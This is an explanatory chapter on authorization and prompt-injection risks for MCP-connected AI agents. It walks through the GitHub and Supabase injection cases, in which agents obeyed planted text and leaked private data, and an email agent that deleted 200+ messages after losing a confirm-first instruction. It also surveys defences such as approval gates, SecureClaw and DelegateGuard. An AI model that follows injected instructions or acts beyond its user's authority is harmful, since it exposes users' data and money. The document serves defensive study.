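Agent frameworks usually run tools inside the developer's own program. An agent can also use tools in separate programs, often operated by other companies, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. A separate tool server is another program that can hold credentials and can use one person's authority on behalf of someone else.

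### Where the credentials sit

Suppose a user asks an agent to list the open bug reports for a project on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. The request travels like this:

1. The planner proposes a tool call.
2. The MCP *client*, which is part of the agent's program, sends the call to an MCP *server*.
3. The server turns the call into a request to GitHub and attaches a credential that GitHub accepts.
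4. GitHub's answer comes back through the server and the client, and the planner reads it.

The client and the server share the executor's work. A server on the user's computer takes its credential, such as an access key the user created earlier, from the computer's settings. A remote server normally relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The user approves the access in a browser, and the client receives an *access token*, a string it attaches to every later request. The token carries *scopes*, which name kinds of access, such as files:read. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes all of this optional.

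GitHub can identify the account from the credential it receives, but it can't determine what the user asked the agent to do or what the planner had just read.

The MCP version of 28 July 2026 also removed sessions, which had linked a client's successive requests (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues an identifier, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. Injected text can influence the arguments a planner passes, so the server has to check that the identifier belongs to the user making the request.

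### GitHub: one account for public and private code

Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public GitHub repository, but only people with permission can read a private repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how text in a public issue could lead an agent to disclose private data.

Invariant Labs set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pac-Man game, then planted an issue containing instructions in the public repository. They asked Claude Opus 4, connected to GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the open issues. The model read the planted text and copied the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but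 Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The agent used the account owner's authority for the benefit of whoever wrote the issue. The server had a record of which account was connected and which repository each call named, and the owner was entitled to make every call. Owners sometimes want to move private material into a public repository, for instance to release finished code. GitHub also had a record of who wrote the issue, and could have determined that this person had no access to the private repositories. But it had no information showing that the planner was now following that person's instructions.

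Invariant Labs concludes that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub alone could not solve the problem with a server patch. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in its May 2026 guidance on MCP, puts more weight on the permissions, saying that users gave the tools blanket access to act for them when access could have been limited to particular repositories or operations. A credential limited to the public repository would have prevented this leak, whatever the model read, but it would not help with a task that needs both repositories.

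Invariant Labs proposed a rule that compares each call with earlier ones. In outline:

refuse the later call if its repository or owner differs from the earlier call's

Enforcing the rule doesn't require knowing why the planner made a request, so the rule would have stopped the demonstration at the first private repository. It also blocks every legitimate task that spans two repositories. Invariant Labs recommends enforcing the rule with its own product.

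In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access keys. The scan is free for public repositories but requires a paid licence for private ones. It closes a common route for stolen credentials, but it would probably have missed the personal details in the demonstration, such as a salary and a plan to move abroad, because they are not credentials.

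### Supabase: reading a customer's message with a developer's role

Supabase provides databases for websites and apps. Its customers can use *row-level security*, a set of rules in the database that determine which rows each role may read or change. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis described a support desk built this way. Pomerium, a company that sells access controls, lists the roles involved:

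| Who | Database role | What the role can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | anon | Creating their own ticket and messages |
| Human support worker | support | Reading and answering tickets, but no sensitive tables |
| Developer's coding assistant | service_role | Every table, with no row-level limits |

The developer asks the assistant, Cursor, to show the latest tickets. One customer's message contains instructions, and the assistant follows them by copying private data from another table into the ticket, where the customer can read it.

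The assistant used the developer's role on behalf of the customer. A human support worker reading the same message would have had a role that could not open the sensitive table. The query sent to the MCP server named the tables but did not indicate whether the developer wanted to access them. The server's query tool accepts any SQL command and runs it as service_role, so the requests it accepts are far too broad.

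Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes General Analysis as writing that service_role bypasses all row-level security. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not bypass row-level security, though the server had operated "at a higher privilege" in this case. The two accounts are compatible, because the database applied its rules, which exempt that role. Supabase also said no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

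Supabase had tried wrapping query results in a warning to the model not to follow commands inside them. It tested the warning on weaker models, which are easier to mislead, and experimented with using other models to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

The server's settings offer firmer limits. According to Supabase's documentation, a read-only mode runs queries as a database user that cannot write, and disables other tools that can make changes. Another setting limits the server to one project. Supabase recommends both, but a developer who copies the basic address from the setup instructions gets neither. The server can then reach every project in the account. Addresses generated in Supabase's dashboard have the settings filled in.

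Read-only mode would have stopped the demonstration, because the assistant leaked the data by writing it into the ticket. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". A read-only role removes one way to send data out. The assistant can still read every table, and it can send out what it reads if it also has an email tool or can open web pages. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode.

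Its strongest advice is never to connect an agent to a production database, and to use a development copy or anonymized data instead. It also suggests CaMeL for companies that run the model themselves. The advice is sound, but Supabase admits that many people who build apps with AI work alone, without a security team, and directly on the production database.

### One approval shared by several programs

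*Security Best Practices*, the Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) own guidance, uses "confused deputy" for a different problem that can occur without a language model. It describes a *proxy server*, an MCP server that connects many clients to an outside service. Clients can register with the proxy automatically, and the proxy uses one fixed client ID with that service for all of them.

The problem develops in this order:

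1. A user connects one client through the proxy and approves the access on the service's consent page.
2. The service stores a cookie in the user's browser, recording that this user has approved the proxy's ID.
3. A different client, controlled by an attacker, registers with the proxy and gets the user to open a connection link.
4. The service sees the familiar ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page.
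5. The proxy completes the connection and gives the new client access in the user's name.

The user approved one client, and the proxy let another use the approval. The service could not distinguish the two clients, but the proxy could, so the guidance requires the proxy to ask for the user's consent itself before sending the user to the service. The proxy must record which clients each user has approved, and its consent page must name the client, the access requested and the address that will receive the result. If the proxy keeps the record in a cookie, the cookie must apply only to the client the user approved.

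In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) still requires separate consent for clients that register automatically. That version also marks automatic registration as outdated and recommends that clients instead identify themselves by a web address where they publish their details. Outdated features stay for at least twelve months, so proxies will have to handle both kinds of client for some time. A proxy that shares one ID among clients of the newer kind also needs separate consent for each.

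The specification also bans *token passthrough*, in which an MCP server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it. A server must accept only tokens issued for its own use, and must obtain a separate token for any service it calls. Otherwise a client could use the server to avoid limits that depend on the caller's identity, and the service's logs might record the wrong caller. An attacker who stole a token from one service could also use it at others.

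Under the ban, the server calls the service with its own token, so the service may no longer receive the limits on the token the client presented, and the server has to enforce them. If the client's token allows the user to read one folder and the server's token can read the whole drive, only the server's check keeps the user inside that folder. The guidance therefore lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks by the server as a common mistake.

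### A user without the right, and a user without the intention

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define a confused deputy much as Gallo does, but more narrowly, because the user must be the authenticated person who started the task. Write (x, y) ∈ R if x has permission to access y. The agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target and

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R

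In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is allowed to for its administrative work, and it uses its own access to answer.

They define indirect prompt injection by two other conditions: some of the instructions that led to the action came from an unauthenticated source, and the action does not serve the user's task. Both are needed because people often want an agent to follow outside instructions. If a user asks for help with a recipe from a website, the instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but following it serves the user's task.

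Checking the user's rights solves the salary case. The executor looks up whether this employee may read the personnel database and rejects the request because they may not. The result is the same however the request was worded or the model interpreted it.

The same check blocks nothing in the GitHub case, because the owner may read the private repository and write to the public one. The developer in the Supabase case was likewise allowed to use service_role. The customer lacked permission but had not started the task, so nobody would have looked up the customer's rights. If the customer had been talking directly to a support agent that ran as service_role, the narrow definition would fit, and the right repair would be to run each query under the customer's own role.

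Other researchers use "confused deputy" more widely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt injection a variant of it, in which an agent uses the human user's authority to follow instructions in untrusted content. This is closer to Hardy's meaning, but the narrower definition is more useful for choosing a repair, because a developer who reads "confused deputy" and adds a check of the user's rights will have fixed only the salary case.

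Checking for injection is much harder, because the executor needs to know which text the planner acted on and whether the action serves the task. Siu and colleagues treat both judgments as ideal functions that real systems can only approximate. In one of their examples, a recipe page tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use. Paying for ingredients serves the task, but the user did not want the page's choice of card, and Siu and colleagues count this as a violation. However, their combined definition excuses an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so the payment would pass its test of sources.

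### Credentials limited to the task

An executor can limit what any instruction achieves even if it cannot determine whose instructions the planner is following. The request in the GitHub demonstration required only a credential that could read issues in the public repository. With that credential alone, the agent would have had no private data to disclose and no way to open a pull request, even if the planted text fully controlled it.

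Under MCP, clients should request only the scopes they need. A server can refuse a call and state which further scope it requires, and the client then asks the user for a new token. The client should request the new scope together with all those it had before, so that it doesn't lose access it may need again. The client's access can therefore grow during a long task. If the user approves write access for one legitimate change, text injected later can use that access too, until the token expires or the client gives it up.

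Scopes, like the permissions on an API key, are often too coarse. For example, files:write does not specify a particular file. MCP lets a server determine the required scopes from a call's arguments, so a developer could define a scope for each repository, but doesn't have to. Someone also has to choose the limits before the agent starts. Invariant Labs, which sells rules that adapt as the agent works, prefers them because it considers ordinary token permissions too rigid for this.

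### Delegation records that keep the original limits

Long chains of programs create another difficulty. A user may instruct an agent that passes part of the work to a second agent, which calls a tool server, which calls a service. If each one uses its own credential, the service at the end knows nothing about the user's limits. Surapani and colleagues propose keeping a record of who passed authority to whom. In a sound system, each step can narrow the authority but never widen it:

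permitted(second agent) ⊆ permitted(first agent) ⊆ permitted(user)

With such a record, the personnel database could refuse the salary request even if it arrived through three agents with administrative access. The agents must not be able to rewrite the record, or it could be forged. MCP does not yet provide such a record. The NSA found in May 2026 that the protocol had no way for parties to exchange role-based permissions when they connect, and the July version's list of changes does not include one.

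In the GitHub case, the record helps only if the user delegated less than their full rights. If an owner delegates "everything I can do", the record will show that the agent was authorized to read the private repository. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a second record of where each piece of content came from and where it may go. Before each call, the executor would check the first record for what authority is available and the second for whether that authority may be used for a call prompted by that text. CaMeL's labels do this inside one agent. Doing it across companies would require GitHub to label an issue as a stranger's text and every later program to preserve the label.

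Surapani and colleagues drew on 89 sources, published up to mid-2026, and identified two main gaps. One is that many systems grant broad access at the start and do not check each call against the task when it is made. Somebody would have to write those checks for a great many tools. A study they cite counted 177,436 tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

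The second gap is the lack of *aggregation bounds*, or limits on what several permitted calls may do together. Reading a private repository and writing to a public one may each be allowed, but together they can leak private data. Invariant Labs' one-repository rule is a simple aggregation bound, and it works because a single server handles both calls. The NSA describes a harder case, in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a separate malicious server, whose tool descriptions induced the agent to disclose the user's WhatsApp messages. The servers were not directly connected, so the WhatsApp server could not have checked the combination. The client handles calls to both, so it is the natural place for such a limit.

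## Executors that tie each approval to one exact action

An executor that requires the user's approval before a risky call also needs a reliable record of the answer. If the planner can write that record, the approval can be forged. For example, the planner might record that the user agreed to a payment because it read so in an email. Remembered permissions and labels that mark documents as public are equally weak evidence if the planner can create or change them.

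Even when a user has genuinely approved a transfer, the executor may carry out a different one, or the same one twice. Several systems published in 2026 therefore store approvals where the planner cannot write, and have the executor compare each approval with the exact action it is about to perform.

### Permissions that an agent remembers wrongly

Agents that work on long tasks keep notes because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In February 2026, an email agent condensed its notes and lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. It then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had asked it only to review. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites this incident and measures how often such errors occur without an attacker.

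In the test, one model reads an organization's history in parts and updates a set of notes. A second model, which never sees the history, receives the notes and a request and decides whether to act. Ordinary software keeps a hidden record of what the organization permits. In one case, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limits the permission to lunches. A purchasing system later lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. That entry does not give the buyer any new permission, but the first model adds refreshments to the notes, and the second model orders them.

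Seven models took turns writing the notes. When they updated structured records one instalment at a time, the notes wrongly permitted up to 45.4 per cent of unauthorized requests. The acting model carried out 99.0 per cent of these wrongly permitted requests. With corrected notes, it carried out one in 390. A more cautious acting model would not have solved the problem, because the notes were its only evidence.

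The note-writing models also wrongly treated the agent's own log as a source of authority. After several rounds in which the log fed back into the notes, they had created 171 permissions that cited only the log, compared with 4 in a control test.

Cerruti and colleagues tried several safeguards. Discarding any permission with an unauthorized source cut unauthorized actions from 23.5 to 7.3 per cent, but also cut legitimate actions from 93.1 to 53.2 per cent. Rebuilding the notes from the full history every three instalments worked better, but the note-writing model had to read up to three times as much text. However, in one purchasing test, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.5 per cent when the rebuild came last and 48.1 per cent when two ordinary updates followed it.

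A firmer remedy is to let the agent write anything in its notes but give those notes no authority. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a memory in which the platform records where each entry came from and ignores the words "user-confirmed" inside an entry unless that record supports them. *PerMIT* (2026) goes further by checking, before a sensitive call, that each argument matches, byte for byte, something the user typed or accepted for that tool. Because this rule checks each value separately, it might still allow a call that combines an account number and an amount the user typed for two different payments.

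### Approval for one call

*Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agent policies, avoids that problem by tying each approval to a whole call. A reviewer can approve sending a specific message to a specific recipient once. The executor rejects a call with a different message or recipient. It also marks the approval as used before it runs the tool, so the planner cannot reuse the approval after a failed attempt.

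Microsoft's agent governance toolkit adopted an "action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol" in September 2026, according to a reference in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026).

### Planner, policy gate, executor and auditor

Qishuai Jing tested this kind of approval in detail in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. The system has four roles:

- The planner drafts an action.
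- The policy gate, an ordinary program with 17 rules, allows the action, denies it or asks a person. If nobody answers, the gate denies it.
- The executor checks the approval again and performs the action.
- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

Jing assumes that the agent itself is the attacker, so the gate, its rules and the log are outside the folders the agent can write to.

The planner can send the gate a shell command, a line of text that the operating system's command interpreter will run. There are many ways to write the same deletion, so a filter that looks for forbidden text may miss some of them. The planner can instead send a structured request, with an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and arguments of set types. The gate can then judge the request without interpreting shell text.

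If the action runs a script, the approval works like this:

1. The planner prepares the script and submits a request to run it.
2. The gate checks the request and records a hash of the script's exact contents.
3. Just before running the script, the executor computes the hash again and refuses if it has changed.
4. The executor records the approval as used.

Jing added steps 3 and 4 after tests revealed two faults that design review had missed. The first version checked the description of the action but not the script, so an agent could get approval and then change the script, much as in OpenSSH's 2015 username flaw. In a live test, two of seven altered scripts deleted a decoy file. After the repair, none of the altered scripts ran. A later version blocked only 77.8 per cent of the agent's attempts to reuse approvals. Making each approval single-use raised that to 100 per cent.

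### The 313 test cases

The benchmark has 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions and 122 disguised ones. Another 31 cases tamper with an approved action or misuse an approval, and 32 break something the system needs, such as its policy file. Jing ran eight variants of the system. The main measure is how many disguised attacks each variant permitted, out of 117 that could actually run:

| Variant | Disguised attacks permitted |
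|---|---|
| Direct execution, no checks | 98.3% |
| Gate that reads command text | 43.6% |
| Full gate, with structured requests also accepted | 30.8% |
| The same, with the executor checking file contents | 30.8% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

Checking file contents made no difference to disguised commands, because their contents did not change after approval. But with the check, the system blocked 90.3 per cent of tampering cases, up from 61.3 per cent. The final drop in the table, from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent, came entirely from the sandbox, which limits what a command can do regardless of how the planner words it.

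These figures count an action as permitted if it is sent to a human for approval, because an agent might find a way to approve its own requests. A deployment with an attentive reviewer might therefore do better.

The complete system wrongly denied 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1 per cent. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox refused them because it let the agent write to fewer folders than the gate did. Matching the two lists of folders would probably prevent some of these denials.

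Jing also tested three models on 59 of the disguised cases, with no protection except an instruction to require approval for dangerous actions. Claude Opus 5 permitted 53, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash permitted 56, and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59. This is a strict measure, because it also counts a model's request for confirmation as permission.

### The same rate from different cases

The 7.7 per cent figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of these, 66 gave a usable result, and 5 of those 66 (7.6 per cent) had an effect.

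The two rates are close by coincidence. The simulation predicted that five of the 94 commands would get through, but none of those did, and five others did. The simulation and the real run agreed on the remaining 84 commands, usable or not, only in that neither showed any effect. On the 66 usable cases alone, the simulation predicted a rate of 3.0 per cent.

One cause was an assumption in the simulation that a sandbox that blocks writes outside the agent's folder also blocks deletions outside it. The real sandbox blocked those deletions only on the drive that held the folder, and one command silently deleted a decoy file on another drive. That was the only clear escape. Three of the other commands deleted files inside the agent's folder, and temporary files that the agent had created made the last result unreliable.

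The sandbox was still valuable. Jing ran 88 commands with and without it. Of those it had refused, 45 went through once it was off, and none that it had allowed were refused without it. But because the totals matched, the error about deletion would have gone unnoticed if nobody had compared individual cases.

### SecureClaw: preview, then commit

Jing's system controls what an agent does, but the planner can still read private data and repeat it elsewhere. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid control both. Suppose an agent has to send an invoice to the person who approves payments:

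1. **Read.** A trusted gateway stores the invoice and gives the planner a reference number and a short summary, with the vendor, amount and due date.
2. **Preview.** The planner proposes sending the invoice to the approver. The gateway adds the identity of the user and the session, and a policy engine approves or denies the complete request.
3. **Commit.** The executor checks that the approval is recent, unused and matches the request. Only then does it replace the reference number with the invoice and send it.

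To compare the approval with the request, the gateway and the executor each compute

h = HMAC(k, Canon(action, user, session, inputs, context))

Canon writes the fields in a fixed form, and HMAC turns the result into a short code that nobody can compute without the secret key k. If the planner changes the recipient after the preview, the executor computes a different code and refuses the request. Even if the policy engine approves a type of action in general, each approval is valid for only one request.

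Ma and Schmid tested the system with GPT-4o mini, an older model, on three benchmarks, including AgentLeak, which measures whether private data escapes, and Agent Security Bench (ASB), which measures whether planted instructions lead to harmful actions.

| Benchmark and measure | Undefended | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 31.5% | 0.6% |
| AgentLeak: attacked cases that leaked data | 94.0% | 3.2% |
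| ASB: attacks that succeeded | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| ASB: tasks completed during an attack | 0.9% | 88.9% |

The attack rate on ASB also stayed at zero in runs with five model versions. The high completion rate depends partly on the fixed message that the executor returns after a refusal, which may suggest a safe alternative, such as saving a draft. In a sample of 50 ASB cases, this raised completion from 70 to 86 per cent.

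An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, showed that reference numbers prevented data leaks, while the commit check was needed to stop unauthorized actions. Without reference numbers, data leaked through messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacked cases and through shared memory in 2. With reference numbers but no commit check, data did not leak through either channel. In a simulated payment system, the commit check blocked four tampered payments that all went through when it was off. In a wider test, it refused all 25 forged, altered or reused approvals and accepted four legitimate requests.

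Those tests cover the attacks that SecureClaw's designers thought of. The benchmark software also confirmed requests automatically where the policy allowed them, so the results do not show whether a person would notice a bad request. Some outside text still reaches the planner, because a summary can include text fields of up to 512 characters.

### One confirmation, two payments

Making approvals single-use does not limit how many an agent can obtain. Suppose a user confirms one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the bank's reply is lost, so the agent asks again and receives a new single-use approval. The executor accepts it because it has not been used before, and the user pays twice.

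In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran agents from three model families 10,152 times and left the result of an action uncertain. Even with no attacker involved, the agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8 per cent of runs, and in 58.0 per cent when the acknowledgement was missing.

Their remedy, CapLease, keeps a permanent record for each pair of action and user confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record instead of a new approval. For a confirmation that allows *b* uses, the system aims to guarantee

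completed effects ≤ admitted calls ≤ issued approvals ≤ *b*

The limit on completed effects holds only if the receiving service recognizes a repeated idempotency key, which ScopeGate also requires for some actions. Otherwise, a retry after a crash may repeat the payment. An ordinary ledger on a server worked equally well, so the protection comes from the permanent record, not the form of the token.

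CapLease also relies on accurate information about each tool. When the researchers put read-only labels on tools that change things, 97.1 per cent of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action. The labels must therefore come from a source the agent cannot edit.

### Signed records and hostile content

Some systems sign the records an agent reads, so that software outside the model can discard forgeries. Leong tested such a system in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), using file deletion as a stand-in for more harmful actions. Leong published the paper in August 2026 and withdrew or narrowed several claims in a corrected version that October.

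Every legitimate memory record carries a code computed with a secret key, and software checks the code before the model sees the record. High-risk tool calls run only with a valid *token*, a signed permission that expires and covers a limited set of actions. The executor checks the token, so the model cannot bypass the check by arguing for the call.

With both defences active, Leong tested four models against attacks through three channels, with 150 trials in each of the 12 combinations. No unauthorized deletion ran, and at least 99.3 per cent of legitimate deletions did. In an earlier test of the token check, three of the four models attempted the forbidden deletion in nearly every trial, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The results show that the checks worked as written, since a forged record never reaches the model and a call without a token never runs. They do not measure how well the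 system would withstand an attacker looking for mistakes in it.

The defences cover only the channels and tools that someone has connected to them. If a developer signs memory records but not tool results, an attacker can put the same instruction in a tool result.

A valid signature also shows only who signed a record. If a trusted component imports and signs a document that contains hostile instructions, the memory check correctly accepts it. The models then attempted the requested action in 62 to 100 per cent of trials. The action never ran when the token check covered it and the importing component could not issue tokens. But in the tests of GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, the token check did not cover the requested action, and the call reached the tool in 38 and 100 per cent of trials respectively.

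The corrected paper adds 1,350 trials in a sandbox with real files. The system rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records, and no deletion outside a token's permitted folder succeeded. In 34 attempts, the path named a link inside the permitted folder that led outside it. Following the link first exposed all 34, which a comparison of the path's text with the folder's name would have allowed. But when signed hostile content contained a request for a deletion *inside* the permitted folder, the agent carried it out in 31 of 42 trials. The token allowed that deletion and did not record whether the user wanted it.

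Leong released no code or data with the corrected version, so other researchers cannot yet rerun these tests directly.

### When an approved agent delegates

An agent may pass part of an approved task to another agent. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) enforces the rule, proposed by Surapani and colleagues, that authority can only shrink as it is passed on. Each grant lists its holder, purpose, types of data, operations and permitted destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate. A monitor outside the models rejects a new grant that adds anything to the old one. If the user cancels the task, the monitor also cancels every grant that descends from it.

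DelegateGuard catches cases that a simple list of permitted destinations would miss. In five tests an agent acted after the user had cancelled the task, and in five others it sent the wrong type of data to a permitted destination. The list allowed all ten actions, while DelegateGuard allowed none of them.

The labels that identify types of data must come from outside the agents. In the design, trusted software attaches them when it fetches the data. In one set of attacks, however, the monitor used the labels an agent declared for its own action, so an agent could send a secret and declare no labels.

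Even correct labels do not prevent leaks if a permitted destination is public. For example, if an agent may comment on a public code review, a monitor that does not check message content cannot distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret, so it must allow both or block both. In tests of complete workflows, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 73 to 20 per cent of attacked runs, and all the remaining leaks went through code-review comments. A filter that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak, but the agent then completed only 20 per cent of ordinary tasks.

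The original grant matters as much as the delegation rules. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to it, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, compared with none under a minimal grant.

### Permitted actions that the user did not want

The four systems keep different things from the planner, and each has its own gaps:

| System | Out of the planner's reach | Left uncovered | Usefulness in tests |
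|---|---|---|---|
| Jing | Gate, policy, log and used approvals | Harmful changes inside the agent's own folder | 48 of 54 ordinary tasks allowed |
| *SecureClaw* | Private data, user identity and direct access to tools that act | Private data in final answers | AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8% |
| Leong | Signing keys and token checks | Signed hostile content and tools without a check | 144 of 150 legitimate deletion requests acted on, after a longer limit on model output |
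| Tran-Truong and colleagues | Grants and cancellations | Secrets sent to permitted public destinations | All ordinary workflows completed |

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks differed greatly. Each DelegateGuard workflow had one legitimate destination, which makes a minimal grant easy to write. SecureClaw was tested on AgentDojo, whose tasks are more varied, and it failed to complete more of them.

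Matching each action exactly to its approval cannot correct an approval that allowed too much. SecureClaw's four remaining failures on AgentDojo were all actions that its policy allowed. In three, the attacker had chosen the person affected, and in the fourth the agent changed the wrong object. Ma and Schmid suggest policies that name the permitted person and object for each stage of a task. A fixed list can name a merchant's usual accounts, as in ScopeGate, but for a new request somebody has to supply the right name from a source the planner cannot influence.
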